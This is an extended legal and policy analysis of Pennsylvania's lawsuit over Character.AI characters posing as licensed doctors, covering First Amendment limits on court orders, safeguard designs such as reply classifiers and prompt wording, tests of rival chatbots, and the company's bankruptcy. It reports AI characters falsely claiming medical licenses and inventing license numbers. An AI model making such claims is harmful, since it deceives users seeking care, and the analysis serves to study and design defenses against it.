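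Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, replied that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it treatment. As applied to Chiles, the law restricted only speech, and it allowed one opinion while forbidding its opposite. The Court sent the case back for much stricter review. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content, a state must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

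NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called the decision a "direct warning" to states that want to control how AI systems communicate. That reading is reasonable for a law telling chatbots which view of a mental illness to take, but much less convincing for a law against fake credentials. Doctors disagree about how to treat depression, and the official view may turn out to be wrong, which was one of Gorsuch's main concerns. There is no comparable debate about whether Emilie has a Pennsylvania license, because the Board issues the licenses and can look it up.

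Pennsylvania would certainly also quote Gorsuch's rejection of Colorado's appeal to history, in which he wrote that licensing laws have traditionally addressed "what qualifications an individual must possess" before practicing. He added that a state's interest in qualifications doesn't automatically let it dictate a professional's point of view. Pennsylvania's ban on presenting oneself as a doctor concerns only qualifications. Chiles was licensed, so the passage isn't a holding about false claims, but it suggests that the Court sees laws about qualifications as different from Colorado's.

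The company could answer with another part of the opinion, where Gorsuch objected to Colorado's comparison of its law to malpractice suits. He reasoned that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury, which leaves room for protected speech. The Board, by contrast, can get an injunction without proving that anyone was harmed. The Board could reply that laws against posing as a doctor are old and specific. Pennsylvania's 1911 statute already included such a ban, while Gorsuch dated the first state counselor-licensing bill to 1976. This history matters because the Court is reluctant to recognize new First Amendment exceptions.

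### Claiming a license and discussing depression

Pennsylvania could try to stop two different things: a character's claim to hold a license, and the conversation that a license is supposed to permit, such as telling a user that his symptoms sound like depression.

A ban on false license claims restricts almost no ideas about medicine. A character could still explain the symptoms of depression, criticize psychiatrists or recommend a walk. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have a fair chance of winning, because it has a strong interest in letting patients know who is a doctor and the ban restricts little other speech.

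A ban on discussing depression would restrict much useful speech. People talk about the illness with friends and read novels whose characters have it. Colorado conceded in *Chiles* that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give. Pennsylvania would find it awkward to explain why a life coach may mention depression but a chatbot may not.

The harder cases lie between the two, where an unlicensed speaker assesses a particular person and recommends treatment. *Chiles* didn't decide whether a state can reserve that kind of speech for licensed people. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that the ruling might make speech-only therapies "effectively unregulatable". Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but thought a law that restricts medical speech without favoring one opinion would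 raise a harder question and might not need strict scrutiny. Pennsylvania's licensing law favors no opinion about depression, so her approach would help the state.

The bans on AI therapy that Ruder counted in seven states may raise this question directly. Where they forbid therapeutic conversation itself, they are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than a law that only stops a chatbot from claiming to be a licensed therapist.

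The order the Pennsylvania Department of State requested doesn't mention titles or license numbers, so it is closer in form to a ban on practicing medicine than to a ban on falsely claiming a license. The Commonwealth told the public it wanted to stop bots from posing as licensed professionals "and providing medical advice", which covers both. But the case the state pleaded is mainly about a false credential.

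This mismatch would help the company if the court read the Act's injunction clause as covering only actual practice. The Board would then have to rely on Emilie's mention of depression and her offer of an assessment, the statements with the best claim to constitutional protection. The Board would face less constitutional risk if it convinced the court that holding forth counts as unlawful practice and then asked for an order limited to that.

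### An order that spares medical drama

Courts are warier of orders that forbid future speech than of penalties for past speech, because an order can block speech before anyone has decided whether it is lawful. Pennsylvania's courts have been especially wary. In *Willing v. Mazzocone* (1978), the state Supreme Court threw out an injunction against a woman who had walked around in public wearing a sign that accused her former lawyers of stealing from her. The court relied on the free speech clause in the state constitution, even though the trial judge had found the accusation false.

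That case involved one woman's sign in a private quarrel, while this one involves a licensing law and a commercial service. The earlier case still gives the company a reason to oppose a preliminary injunction, which would restrict characters before the judge finally decides whether their claims are protected. A permanent order, issued after the court has found that specific statements break the law, would be easier to defend.

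The wording of an order also matters. If it merely repeated the phrase "unlawful practice of medicine and surgery," the company would not know whether it could keep a character like Dr. Watson, and might remove every doctor on the site to be safe. An order against characters calling themselves "doctor" would be clearer but worse, because it would also cover hospital dramas and historical role-play that have misled nobody.

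A better order would bar the company from letting its characters claim to hold a real medical license, or give a license number, while offering to assess or treat a user in Pennsylvania. Emilie's answer would violate it. Watson could still say he has a London degree and tell stories about his patients. A surgeon in a hospital drama could tell a user playing a nurse that she is licensed in Pennsylvania, because she isn't offering to treat the user.

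The order would still slightly limit some role-play, since a user who enjoys pretending to be a psychiatrist's patient might want the psychiatrist to produce a license. An exception for users who are playing someone else might have excused the conversation that led to the lawsuit, because the investigator had set up a character of his own before he met Emilie. Since the scene can go on without a valid-sounding license, the loss seems small compared with the risk to a user who takes the license seriously.

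The court could instead require characters to say, when asked, that they have no license. That would tell users more, but it would compel speech, and *NIFLA* makes compelled notices risky. The pregnancy centers in that case also challenged a California rule requiring unlicensed centers to disclose on site and in their advertising that they had no license. The Supreme Court thought the state had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice and had made it too burdensome. Even a billboard with a two-word slogan would have had to carry a 29-word statement.

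Pennsylvania has better evidence of a need, because a character has claimed to hold one of its licenses. A short correction in reply to a direct question would be a much lighter burden than a notice in every advertisement. But the Court's more lenient treatment of factual disclosures applies to commercial speech, which may not include a free conversation with a fictional character. A ban on the false claim avoids that dispute, because the company could comply without a disclosure by having the character change the subject.

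Any such order would have to allow for the fact that Character.AI can make its language model less likely to produce a forbidden sentence but probably can't guarantee that it never will. If every false license number could put the company in contempt of court, it would have a strong reason to ban medical characters, and users would lose the fiction that the order's careful wording was supposed to protect. The court could reduce that incentive by ordering reasonable steps to prevent false license claims and penalizing the company only if it failed to take them.

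## Design measures other than a disclaimer

If the Commonwealth Court ordered Character Technologies to take reasonable steps against false license claims, the company could act when a user creates or searches for a character, when it writes the model's instructions, just before a reply appears, or after a user complains.

No chatbot has a medical license, so software can identify a character's false claim to one without checking the medical board's registry. It only has to recognize that the character is claiming a license, which is much easier than checking whether the claim is true. Kindroid, a rival company, said in its own defense that its model can't look up a number in the registry, but this limitation is a smaller obstacle than it seems.

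### When a user creates a character

Software could check a character's name, description, greeting and definition when the creator saves them, then reject the character, ask for changes, or attach an internal tag for other parts of the site to use. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that Character Technologies puts its advice disclaimer on characters described as doctors or therapists, so the company must already have some way of identifying medical characters.

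A ban on medical professions would have blocked Emilie, whose description begins "Doctor of psychiatry", but also Dr. Watson and every surgeon in a hospital drama. A ban on claiming a license would have allowed those characters and, on the public evidence, Emilie as well, because her listing doesn't mention a license.

A filter that searched character descriptions for claims of a license would have caught only one of the five popular characters in the Consumer Federation of America's January 2026 tests. That character, "North", had 1.3 million interactions and was described as "a licensed therapist". The psychiatrist character, with 4.8 million interactions, was described as "trained to diagnose and treat mental health conditions", and the other three offered support or advice.

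Checking descriptions also can't detect what the model will make up later. The federation's test character had an honest description but still claimed to have a license. A tag may therefore be more useful than a ban, since it would identify which characters to check later.

Character.AI's written rule against medical advice is unusual: ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition* lists such a clause on only 2 of 325 platforms. But the company was not enforcing the rule very strictly, since the federation found its five characters just by searching for words like "therapist".

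### In search results

Pennsylvania's investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry". Some people who do the same may want a real psychiatrist, so the site could leave medical characters out of the results for health-related searches. Or it could first show a page with a crisis line and a directory of real clinics, and let users who want fiction click through.

Leaving Emilie out of the search results would probably have kept the investigator from finding her, though anyone with a link could still have opened the chat. The extra page wouldn't have stopped him, because he was looking for characters that posed as professionals, but it might have stopped someone who was actually depressed.

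This measure barely restricts fiction, since creators keep their characters and a user who wants to play a scene in a psychiatrist's office needs only one more click. But it wouldn't have changed anything Emilie wrote, so it is a weak response to a law that forbids the claim itself.

### In the model's standing instructions

The company could add a sentence to its own part of the prompt requiring the character to say that it is an AI and has no license if a user asks about credentials. The investigator's question about Pennsylvania would have triggered that instruction.

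Diep's neurosurgeon experiment suggests that such a sentence would help, but only if the company words it carefully. Models acknowledged being an AI far more often when Diep told them to answer honestly about their "true nature", but the general instruction "Always prioritize honesty" raised the rate by only 3.5 percentage points. A line asking Character.AI's characters to be truthful would probably have had little effect on Emilie.

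The more specific instruction raised the rate by over ten percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. Model size explained very little of the difference between models, so choosing a larger one wouldn't have been a reliable fix. Character Technologies would have to test the instruction on its own model, and again whenever it changed models.

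Getting models to disclose that they are AI may be especially difficult when they play medical characters. In their first answers, models acknowledged being an AI 35.4% of the time as a financial advisor but only 3.8% as a neurosurgeon. The profession may not fully explain the difference, because Diep gave the neurosurgeon a more impressive biography, with 25 years of experience at top medical centers. A model that admits to being an AI could also still make up a license number.

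Standing instructions may also become less effective in a long chat. In the federation's tests, the characters became less resistant to stopping medication as the conversations went on.

Requiring a character to say it is an AI when a user asks about its credentials can interrupt fiction. A surgeon character, for example, will break the scene if a user playing a nurse asks whether she is licensed. Brian Davison, a computer scientist at Lehigh University, told Smith that interrupting a chatbot every 60 seconds with a reminder would make people less interested in long conversations. An answer that appears only when someone asks about credentials would bother far fewer people.

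### In a check on each reply

Before the user sees a reply, a second program called a classifier, which sorts text into categories, could check whether the character claims to hold a professional license. If it flagged a reply, the site could have the model write another one or show the reply with a correction beside it.

Character.AI already screens its model's output with classifiers and monitors what users type, according to the technology news site Candid.Technology. Those classifiers detect sensitive or inappropriate content, but the company could train another to detect claims to hold a medical license.

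Almost any check for licensure claims would have caught "I actually am licensed in PA", and the license number in the same conversation would have been even easier to catch. The check would work whether the idea of a license came from the creator, the user or the model, and it wouldn't weaken as the chat got longer. It would miss some unusual wordings, such as "fully accredited in the Keystone State".

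The classifier would block a small set of fictional lines, such as one in which a surgeon shows her license to a hospital inspector. The company could allow many of these by flagging a license claim only when the character has also offered to assess or treat the user, as in the limited court order suggested earlier. But the classifier would then have to interpret more of the conversation and would probably make more mistakes.

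### A broad filter and a narrow one

An example shows why filters aimed at whole characters go wrong. The figure of 18 million characters comes from the petition, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose 0.1% of the characters, or 18,000, present themselves as medical professionals, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Medical characters | Other characters |
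|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17,100 | 179,820 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 17,802,180 |

The filter rarely misclassifies medical or non-medical characters, but about 91% of the characters it flags aren't medical, because non-medical characters outnumber medical ones by 999 to 1. If the company deleted every character the filter flagged, it would remove more than ten non-medical characters for each medical one, and many of the medical ones would be harmless characters like Watson.

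People could review the flagged characters instead. At a minute each, that would take one reviewer about 82 forty-hour weeks, so a small team could manage it. But Character.AI may have many more characters than this. In guidelines quoted by ConductAtlas, the company refers to "hundreds of millions" of user-created characters. With 200 million characters and the same error rates, the filter would wrongly flag about 2 million.

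A narrower check could screen replies only for claims to hold a real license. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that characters write 100 million replies a day and 1,000 of them contain such a claim. With the same error rates as the broad filter, this check would do even worse, catching 950 false claims and wrongly flagging about a million other replies every day.

A narrow check therefore has to be much more accurate, and it probably can be, because "Licensed in PA" followed by a number is more distinctive than a medical theme. If the check wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other replies, it would flag about 1,000 of them a day alongside the 950 false claims. The company would have to test whether its classifier could be that accurate.

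A check that wrongly flags a reply would also do less damage than a filter that wrongly removes a character. The model would write a different sentence and the story would continue, whereas removing a character takes it away from its creator and everyone who talks to it.

### After a user complains

In an announcement quoted in TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, Character Technologies said that it removes characters that violate its terms, both on its own initiative and after user reports, and adds them to blocklists. Emilie was still on the site after about 45,500 interactions. There is no public evidence of whether anyone had reported her.

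User reports are a weak check on this kind of falsehood because a user who believes that Emilie is a doctor has no reason to report her. Most complaints will come from people who weren't fooled. Removing Emilie also leaves the model unchanged, so another psychiatrist character could still make up a license.

Character.AI could treat a complaint about an invented license as a sign of a wider problem. It could ask every character with a medical tag the question that led to the invented license and count how many give a license number. This test would not block any fiction by itself. Blocking the word "psychiatrist" would be quicker, but it would also remove harmless characters.

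### Spotlight PA's test of ten services

The other role-play sites face the same choices. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) tested ten popular companion and role-play chatbots that Spotlight PA found through online articles and message boards. On each service, a reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to create one, then gave the chatbot a list of hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

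Chatbots on five of the services, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character with more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested depression, asked about family history and claimed to have practiced for five years. It gave 12345 as its license number, which even a crude check on replies would have caught.

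When asked if it was a doctor, Replika's chatbot at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Once the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it supplied a license number. Diep's models changed in much the same way once he gave them a profession.

White doesn't name the other five services or describe what their chatbots wrote, but he reports that, in the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

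Replika told Spotlight PA that it "is not a medical triage service" and that it had "taken measures" in response to valid concerns in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but didn't say what those measures were. Kindroid explained that a model playing a physician makes up a license number just as it makes up a patient's history. That is probably right, but it also means the company can predict that the model will give a false number and could screen for it. The other three companies didn't respond to questions about their safeguards.

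The test shows that the problem isn't limited to Character.AI, but it is too small to show how common the problem is. If the ten services had been a random sample, five out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about a quarter to three quarters. But the reporter chose popular services. The reporter also doesn't seem to have repeated the conversations many times, so a chatbot that claimed no license might have claimed one in another conversation.

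The comparison with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is encouraging because it suggests that language models don't have to claim licenses. But those are general-purpose assistants, which can drop a role and still be useful. A role-play site has to prevent the false claim while keeping the doctor in character for the rest of the story.

### What Character.AI has changed

Apart from its disclaimers, most of Character.AI's known changes were meant to protect minors. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers, with stricter classifiers. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) described this model as an attempt to avoid sensitive or suggestive replies. Users of all ages also began getting a notice after an hour on the site.

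Harrison Dupré reports in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that the company later appeared to block minors from many of its most popular characters, including ones based on celebrities and well-known fiction. The company can therefore hide a category of characters from one group of users, and it could likewise hide medical characters from people who search for mental health care.

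The largest change came in October 2025, when Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by November 25. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this would affect about 10% of users. The company explained that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban took effect.

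Critics doubted that the ban went far enough. Meetali Jain, whose organization represented Megan Garcia, told Fortune (2025) that the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages and had left in place the features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of state attorneys general later objected that the ban covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, doesn't apply to a feature called Stories, and is voluntary.

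None of these limits on minors would have affected the investigator, who was an adult. But they show that the company will accept a large loss of activity when it thinks a risk is serious enough. A check for license claims would reduce activity much less. It would also address the problem more directly than filters addressed concerns about teenagers. Those concerns were partly about long, open-ended conversation itself, whereas a false license claim is a specific statement that software can look for.

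The attorneys general want any buyer of the platform to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. If that means every character with a medical title, it is a version of the broad filter and poses the same risk to harmless fiction. If it means only characters that claim real credentials, the buyer would have to check what characters write in chats, since Emilie's listing never mentioned a license.

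### Whether a feasible fix creates a legal duty

Character Technologies could agree that all these measures are possible and still deny that the law required any of them. This objection is sound as a general point. A bookstore, for example, could hire doctors to check every health book it sells, but the law doesn't require it to.

Design measures other than a disclaimer would matter more in Kentucky's case than in Pennsylvania's. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's products are defective and that the company is running an experiment on the public without any safety measures (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The claim about safety measures is exaggerated, since the company has classifiers and a teen model. Still, in a suit over a defective product, a practical and safer alternative can be important evidence. The Pennsylvania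 Department of State alleges that the company did something the Medical Practice Act forbids, and doesn't allege any defect or any duty to design the site in a particular way.

The importance of a feasible fix to the Board's case depends on which of its two accounts the court accepts. If the company itself claimed a license by using its AI system, the Board doesn't need to prove that a fix was available, because § 422.10 doesn't excuse a false claim that was hard to prevent. If the company only "allowed" Emilie to pose as a doctor, feasibility matters much more, because a company can hardly be said to have allowed what it couldn't have stopped. Character Technologies would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have stopped her when it already identifies medical characters, screens replies and removes characters that break its rules.

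But using those tools as evidence against the company could discourage others from building them. Congress passed Section 230 partly because of this problem. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, in part because it screened them, which gave other services a reason not to screen. A court could avoid that mistake by relying on what the company knew about false licenses and how it responded, rather than on the fact that it had filters.

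Legislators can also require design measures by statute. Smith reports that Pennsylvania's Senate voted 49 to 1 in March 2026 for a bill that would require companion chatbot operators to build safeguards against content encouraging self-harm and to direct users in crisis to real help. Character.AI could cite the bill, along with other states' chatbot laws, as a sign that existing law imposes no such duty. That argument has some force for self-harm but less for false claims of a medical license, because the Medical Practice Act already prohibits those claims and leaves speakers to work out how to avoid making them.

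Davison, who supported the bill's approach to users in crisis, expected that "whatever is built will probably be imperfect" but preferred that to nothing. Lawmakers can write a design duty that accepts imperfect safeguards, but the Medical Practice Act has no such allowance. If the model's words count as the company's own, then in the invented example above, a company that installed the narrow check could still be breaking the law with each of the 50 license claims it missed per day.

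## Where the case stands after Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, five months after Pennsylvania sued, and expects to transfer the platform to a new owner around the end of the year. It may therefore no longer be running any characters by the time a court decides what it must do about false license claims.

As of December 6, 2026, there were no public reports of a response from Character.AI, a hearing, an order, a ruling on the disclaimers, a transfer to another court or a settlement in No. 220 MD 2026, though some filings may have gone unreported. The company's response was due about a month after the state served it on May 1. In a notice attached to the petition, the Pennsylvania Department of State warned that if the company failed to respond, the case could proceed without it and the court could enter judgment without further notice.

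### The bankruptcy and the auction

On October 12, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The case, No. 26-11603, is before Judge Brendan Shannon in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but didn't name any lawsuit. It hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running and said it would otherwise shut the platform down.

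Disney agreed at the start to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. This made Disney the "stalking horse", a first bidder whose offer sets the minimum for other bids. The company offered the app, the brand and the user accounts for sale separately. Shannon approved the bidding rules on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

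Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day, made the opening bid of $10 million for the platform, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog objected to making the company the lead bidder, but withdrew the objection after learning that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the company. Shannon then approved it, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

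Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1. The company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), valuing the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license at the original price. Immersive Holdings will be entitled to buy the platform if the deal with Smirks and Pangs does not close.

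The announcement promises that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, so any psychiatrist characters on the site when the sale closes will probably stay there. The announcement also describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards but doesn't mention the disclaimers.

Neither sale is final until Shannon approves it. The sale hearing was originally scheduled for December 3 and 4, but the company announced new dates of December 7 and 8, so there was no outcome to report as of December 6. The company expected to close both deals around December 31.

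### Pennsylvania and the other states' objections

On October 14, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, and 39 other attorneys general filed a notice of their concerns in the bankruptcy. Sunday is separately elected, while the Department of State and the Board, which brought Pennsylvania's suit, answer to the governor's administration. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the notice. The Illinois office noted that some characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. The states also worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary safety measures, and reserved the right to challenge any sale.

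The notice quoted a chatbot that posed as a therapist during testing and promised to keep whatever the user shared "just between you and me". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cited that promise in arguing that Shannon should pause the sale until he knew how the company had built its models and whether it had a right to the data. The promise resembles Emilie's claim to be licensed, since a user who took it as fiction would lose nothing, but one who believed it might have revealed things that are now part of a sale.

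The states had nine conditions for any buyer, including removing characters that hold themselves out as doctors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of them. The contract also excluded investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a "material adverse effect", its test for serious problems on the company's side. A bidder who accepted those terms would have had trouble using such an investigation to get out of the deal.

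Thirty-two states objected, in part, that the bidding rules shut out offers between $15.2 million and $21.7 million that would have left the company with more money than Disney's offer, according to *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026). On October 30, Shannon indicated he would overrule the objections to the rules.

In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the platform. Giella lists Pennsylvania among them, along with Kentucky, which has its own suit against the company. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character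 AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would have had no duty to honor users' requests to delete their data.

Character.AI's privacy policy also seems to offer weaker support for a sale of user data than that of 23andMe, the genetic testing company that sold its customers' data in bankruptcy. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that 23andMe, in every version of its privacy statement since 2007, had warned customers that a sale of the business might include their data and promised that the statement would bind the buyer. A lawyer told Giella that, according to the attorneys general, Character.AI had said it would not sell users' personal information.

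At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale. In its December announcement, the company denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer and said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to Smirks and Pangs. Excluding minors' data addresses part of the states' objection, but Smirks and Pangs will still receive adults' chats.

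In this dispute, only the condition about characters posing as doctors has much to do with whether a character may claim a medical license. If Shannon required the buyer to remove every such character, Pennsylvania would get more from the bankruptcy court than the Board has asked the Commonwealth Court for, without any judge deciding whether the disclaimers were a defense.

### The automatic stay

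A bankruptcy petition immediately triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company and keeps creditors from racing to seize its remaining assets. But the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for a government enforcing its "police and regulatory power", which covers laws protecting public health and safety. The government can start or continue such a lawsuit and enforce any resulting judgment except one for money.

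Courts applying the exception usually ask whether the government is protecting the public or trying to collect something for itself. The Board's suit easily passes that test because medical licensing is one of the oldest uses of the police power and the Board seeks an order rather than a payment.

Character Technologies might reply that obeying the order would cost money, because it would have to build and test a filter for license claims. The Third Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984). Pennsylvania's environmental agency had asked the Commonwealth Court, the same court the Board chose, to order a bankrupt coal company to repair damage at its mines. The repairs would have used money that creditors wanted. The Third Circuit held that the stay didn't apply, because an order to fix a continuing harm doesn't become a money judgment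 when compliance is expensive. That decision binds the bankruptcy court in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit.

The Board therefore doesn't need Shannon's permission to continue. The company could ask him for a separate injunction against the suit, but it would have to explain why a ban on false license claims threatened the sale. The company also can't move the suit to federal court under the statute usually used for bankruptcy-related cases, because that statute excludes suits that enforce a government's police power.

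The stay would matter if the Commonwealth Court issued an order and fined the company for disobeying it. Pennsylvania would then probably have to seek payment through the bankruptcy case, alongside the other creditors. That would make the order harder to enforce against a company with no money to spare, though the court could still direct the people running it to comply.

### State law during the bankruptcy

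Bankruptcy also doesn't suspend the Medical Practice Act. A federal statute, section 959(b) of the Judicial Code, requires whoever manages a bankrupt business to follow the valid laws of the state where its property is located. In a Chapter 11 case, the company's existing management usually stays in charge. If another character claimed to have a Pennsylvania license in December, the Board could add that statement to its case.

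The Medical Practice Act applies to Character.AI because the company reaches patients in Pennsylvania, and nothing in the Bankruptcy Code gives a bankrupt company a general exemption from licensing laws. The company would therefore gain little by objecting that section 959(b) refers to the state where the property is and that its offices are in California. Some courts have held that the duty in section 959(b) doesn't apply to a business that has stopped operating and is only selling its property, but Character.AI is still open to users.

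This duty makes the next few weeks legally different from the period after the sale closes. Until the closing, Character Technologies, the respondent, controls the model and can change what it writes, so it can comply with a Board order. After that, it will no longer run the site.

### A sale "free and clear"

The company wants to sell its property "free and clear" of other people's claims and interests. Buyers pay more for property without old lawsuits attached, which leaves more money for creditors. The Bankruptcy Code allows such a sale only under certain conditions, such as when the holder of an interest consents or could be forced to accept money instead.

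Courts have read this power broadly. In a 2003 case, the Third Circuit let American Airlines buy the assets of bankrupt Trans World Airlines free of employment discrimination claims, including some that a federal agency had brought. In January 2026, a bankruptcy judge in Texas held that a buyer of card rooms could take them free of successor liability claims despite a union's objection, according to *Bankruptcy Court Rejects Union Challenge to $28 Million Gaming Asset Sale*. ABI's *Bowflex Inc., In re* summarizes another recent ruling, from New Jersey, that barred customers from suing the buyer of a fitness company over dumbbells sold before the sale.

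These cases make it unlikely that Smirks and Pangs would be liable for what Emilie told the investigator in early 2026. They apply much less well to the Board's request for an order, because the Third Circuit relied partly on the airline workers' claims having a money value, which let the workers share in the sale proceeds. The Board can't accept payment in return for letting unlicensed characters call themselves doctors. In a 1993 case about a bankrupt company's hazardous waste, the Third Circuit held that New Jersey's demand for a cleanup was not a "claim" in bankruptcy, because the state had no right to take money instead.

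An earlier version of the bidding rules treated silence as consent, which could have counted against the Board, since it may not have been watching the bankruptcy closely. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the clause is gone. Pennsylvania has also not been silent, since its attorney general objected, though on different grounds from the Board's.

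The state's safest course would be to ask Shannon to include a sentence in the sale order preserving the state's power to enforce licensing laws against the buyer. Governments often request such wording in bankruptcy sales. It would place little burden on the buyer unless the buyer planned to rely on characters that claim medical licenses.

### Whether an order would bind the buyer

An injunction normally binds the parties to the case and people who knowingly help them violate it. Smirks and Pangs is not a party to Pennsylvania's suit. The US Supreme Court said in 1945 that an injunction can sometimes bind a company's successors, for example when the company transfers its business to evade the order. A sale to an outside investor through a supervised auction doesn't look like evasion, and a free-and-clear order would give the buyer another argument that it hadn't inherited the injunction.

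Even if the Board won an order against Character Technologies before the end of December, it probably couldn't enforce it against the new owner, Smirks and Pangs, without further proceedings. The Board could ask the Commonwealth Court to add Smirks and Pangs to the case, but it would need new allegations about the new owner because the petition describes only what Character Technologies did.

The sale could also end the existing case without a decision. Once Character Technologies no longer runs characters, it can argue that the case is moot because an order to stop would be pointless. Pennsylvania courts make exceptions for disputes of great public importance and for conduct that is likely to recur but escape review. The Board could invoke the first exception, but a judge might prefer to wait for a case against a company that still has a chatbot.

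A win for the Board would not necessarily settle anything about the disclaimers either. A company selling everything it owns has little reason to pay lawyers to fight an order it will never have to obey. If Character.AI stopped defending itself or agreed to the order, the court might never consider the disclaimers.

### A new suit against the buyer

If the characters stay online, Pennsylvania's best option is probably to sue their new owner, Smirks and Pangs, over what the characters write after the sale closes. A sale order can free a buyer from liability for the seller's past conduct, but not for the buyer's own later violations of state law. An investigator could search the site again after the closing, pick a psychiatrist character and ask whether it had a Pennsylvania license. If it claimed one, Smirks and Pangs would have been running the service that generated the claim.

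The Board would have to be careful about how it used the Emilie case against Smirks and Pangs. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, a new company bought its business under a sale order. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York later described that order as freeing the buyer from claims based on the old company's conduct. Texas sued the new company over data privacy in August 2024, and the bankruptcy court ordered the state to strike allegations from its complaint, according to JD Supra's *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*. The new company could therefore still use the order against a state 15 years after the sale. The Board's complaint should rest on new conversations and mention the Emilie case, if at all, only as something Smirks and Pangs knew about.

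The buyer might still try to bring the dispute before a bankruptcy judge. Paul, Weiss' *Restructuring & Debt Capital Solutions Group Bulletin* (2026) describes a case in which California argued that a bankruptcy court couldn't stop it from using its police power in state court. The opposing trust replied that an injunction in a bankruptcy plan bound California like any other creditor. The trust's argument is more plausible for old debts than for future instances of a character claiming to be licensed.

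In a new suit, the Board could also attach a full transcript and screenshots of the disclaimers, which its first petition lacked, and it could ask for a narrower order. The buyer would have taken over the site after widely reported warnings about characters posing as doctors. That timing would support an allegation that the buyer "allowed" the characters to continue.

The state should also obtain Emilie's character definition and the company's instructions to the model before the old case ends. Those records may move to the buyer along with the platform, and the Board might then have to seek them from a company that isn't a party to the suit. The Board could ask both companies now to preserve them.

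None of this will happen if the sales fail and there is no other buyer. The characters would then go offline with the rest of the platform, and an injunction would have little left to stop.
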